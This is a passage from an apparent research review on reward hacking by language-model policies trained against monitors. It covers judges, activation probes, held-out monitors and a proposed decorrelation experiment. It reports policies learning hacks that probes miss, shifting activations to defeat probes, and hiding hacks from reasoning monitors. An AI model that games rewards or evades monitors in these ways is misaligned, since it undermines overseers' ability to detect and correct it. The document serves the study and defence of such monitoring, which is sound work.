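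Of the features reported, the share of comments in the code had the strongest correlation with the judge's accuracy on hacks, at −0.12, so hacks with more comments were more likely to pass. But comments made up less of the code in hacks with the judge (26%) than without it (33%). Decorrelating the judge from code comments alone would probably have changed little. All these correlations are weak, so no single feature explains much of the judge's failure.

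A policy can get past a probe by writing hacks that the probe would have missed from the start, or because its activations have changed so that the probe no longer recognises hacks it used to catch. Wong and colleagues separated the two by running the trained policy's answers through the original model and comparing the probe's scores on the two models. Policies first learned to write hacks that the probe missed, and their activations shifted only after hacking had become common.

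Stronger penalties reduced hacking but increased this shift. At the highest setting, where the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and twice as large as the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed and produced only incorrect answers. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them prevented the shift, but policies could still learn hacks that the probe missed.

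The researchers also trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs in the coding environment. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds, the probe prevented hacking completely and the activations didn't shift. With new seeds, it still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the original probe.

In the medical and biography environments, Wong and colleagues lowered the threshold, used easier training problems, and either used a stronger judge or, for probes, dropped flagged answers. With a judge, these changes together reduced hacking by 23 percentage points in the medical environment and 86 in the biography environment, compared with no monitor. The improved probe worked nearly as well on the medical questions but reduced invented facts in the biographies by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about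 30% of those that emerged. No intervention eliminated hacking without reducing performance. Larger policies might also find subtler ways around a monitor.

### Whether the penalty changes what the monitor can see

The way a penalty enters training may determine whether a probe survives. Suppose the score $s$ comes from the policy's own activations. The gradient of the average score then has two parts:

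$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}\big[s\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s\big].$$

The first part makes low-scoring answers more likely. The second part changes the activations behind a given answer to lower its score, which directly trains the policy to defeat the probe. An ordinary penalty on the reward uses only the first part.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without the second part. Including it made the policy hack less but made the original probe much less reliable, whereas the probe stayed largely reliable without it. In most settings, a new linear probe trained on the updated model could recover the concept, though this requires fresh labelled examples.

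Wong and colleagues' policies are a counterexample, since their activations shifted under an ordinary reward penalty, possibly because hacking had become common in those runs and there was more to gain from hiding it. That can't be the whole explanation, because training against the probe built from earlier hacks caused a similar shift in new runs, where the probe kept hacking down.

Penalties can also affect what a policy writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but solutions showed 26% more of the traits associated with hacking. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

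If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about 10%. A monitor that looked for hacking-related words would have shown a large improvement as the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

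The effect may be weaker in other models. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models do.

### Held-out monitors

A developer can train against one monitor and keep a second, *held-out* monitor only for checking the result. This works if what the policy learns about the first doesn't also defeat the second.

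Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested a monitor on a policy that had never trained against it. They prepared the monitor on GPT-OSS-20B, which rarely hacked, using examples written by another language model. Some examples used an exploit, some considered it but solved the problem honestly, and some never mentioned it. The second group keeps the monitor from flagging every mention of an exploit as a hack. The monitor stayed fixed while reinforcement learning made the model hack frequently. On 553 answers from the resulting model, it flagged every hacked answer and 14 others, ten of which contained reasoning about an exploit. Its AUROC for individual tokens was 0.995.

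That policy changed a great deal, but its training did not reward evading the monitor. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then used the monitor to guide training, and hacking stayed near zero even when they doubled the run's length. This is a better result than in most of Wong and colleagues' runs, although the model, the monitor and the environment all differed.

Wong and colleagues' held-out judges did worse. In three runs with the Qwen3 judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. The four had performed similarly on fixed data before training, so a developer could not have learned from that test that they shared weaknesses.

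Low overlap between judges' errors on fixed data isn't much reassurance either. In Weng and colleagues' tests, any two judges both changed their verdicts on fewer than 20% of the transcripts where at least one did. But those changes came from rewording the rules, whereas training pushes a policy toward answers that look innocent, and what looks innocent to one language model may well look innocent to another.

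A held-out monitor can also fail in a way that a developer can fix by lowering its threshold. Suppose hacks used to score around 0.9 and honest answers around 0.1, with a threshold of 0.5. If training the policy moves these scores to 0.4 and 0.05, the monitor misses every hack, but its AUROC is unchanged and a lower threshold would catch them. If both kinds of answer score 0.3, no threshold can separate them. Developers therefore need to measure both the catch rate at the original threshold and the AUROC.

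### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained a monitor with an adversary. Searches of papers posted since June 2025 found no test of gradient reversal or a similar adversarial method on a detector of deception or reward hacking, let alone one that then trained a policy against the detector. In the closest work, von Klinski and colleagues changed the training data, and Yoo and Skapars selected directions. Fel and colleagues penalise reliance on a chosen concept, but in the model being trained rather than its monitor.

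Wong and colleagues recommend evaluating judges for "robustness and error de-correlation". Their simulated monitors show the benefit of random errors, but not whether decorrelating a real monitor from a few named features would provide any of that benefit. Their coding environment is public and would suit an experiment to test this.

**Features.** The monitor would learn to ignore three features that a program can measure: answer length, the share of code that is comments, and the amount of prose around the code. At least two more, such as formatting and confident wording, would stay hidden from the adversary so that the experimenters could detect a shift towards them. Unmonitored runs would supply the hacks. For each hack and each honest answer, the experimenters would write versions with different feature values around the same working code, so that every combination is well represented.

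An adversary would predict the three features from the monitor's score alone, separately among hacks and among honest answers. The experimenters would try several values of $\lambda$ and run policy training with each.

Before policy training starts, a fresh attacker would try to recover the features from the frozen monitor's scores. The matched versions also allow a direct test of counterfactual invariance by counting how often the monitor's verdict changes when only the wrapping around the code changes.

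**Policy training.** Each policy would train against one frozen monitor, with the same penalty and the same false-alarm rate on honest answers across policies. In the first round, the monitor should read either the text or the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The policy's own activations could shift during training, and decorrelation on the old activations offers no protection against that. A second round could test monitors that read the policy's own activations.

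The following monitors would separate the possible explanations for any benefit:

| Monitor | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Baseline |
| Adversarially decorrelated | The method under test |
| Adversarial training with shuffled feature labels | Does any adversary help, whatever it predicts? |
| Ordinary, with random errors added to match the decorrelated monitor's accuracy | Does a noisier penalty explain the result? |
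| Trained on the balanced versions, with no adversary | Does the adversary add anything to better data? |
| Simulated random errors at the same accuracy | How well could complete decorrelation do? |

Runs with no monitor and with the true labels would mark the two extremes.

**Measurements.** The main outcome is how often the trained policy hacks, according to the environment's labels. The experimenters would also record honest performance, the catch rate and AUROC of both the monitor and a held-out judge on the policy's new answers, and all five features throughout training.

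Ten seeds per monitor would probably be too few. If eight of ten runs hacked with the ordinary monitor and three of ten with the decorrelated one, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The same proportions with 20 seeds per monitor would give about 0.004.

If decorrelation works, the catch rate on the policy's own hacks should stay close to its value on the audit data. If the catch rate falls while the three named features hold steady and one of the hidden ones rises, the policy has found a substitute, as Lamparth and colleagues describe for reward models. If the catch rate falls with no change in any of the five, the monitor's exploitable errors depend on an unmeasured feature.
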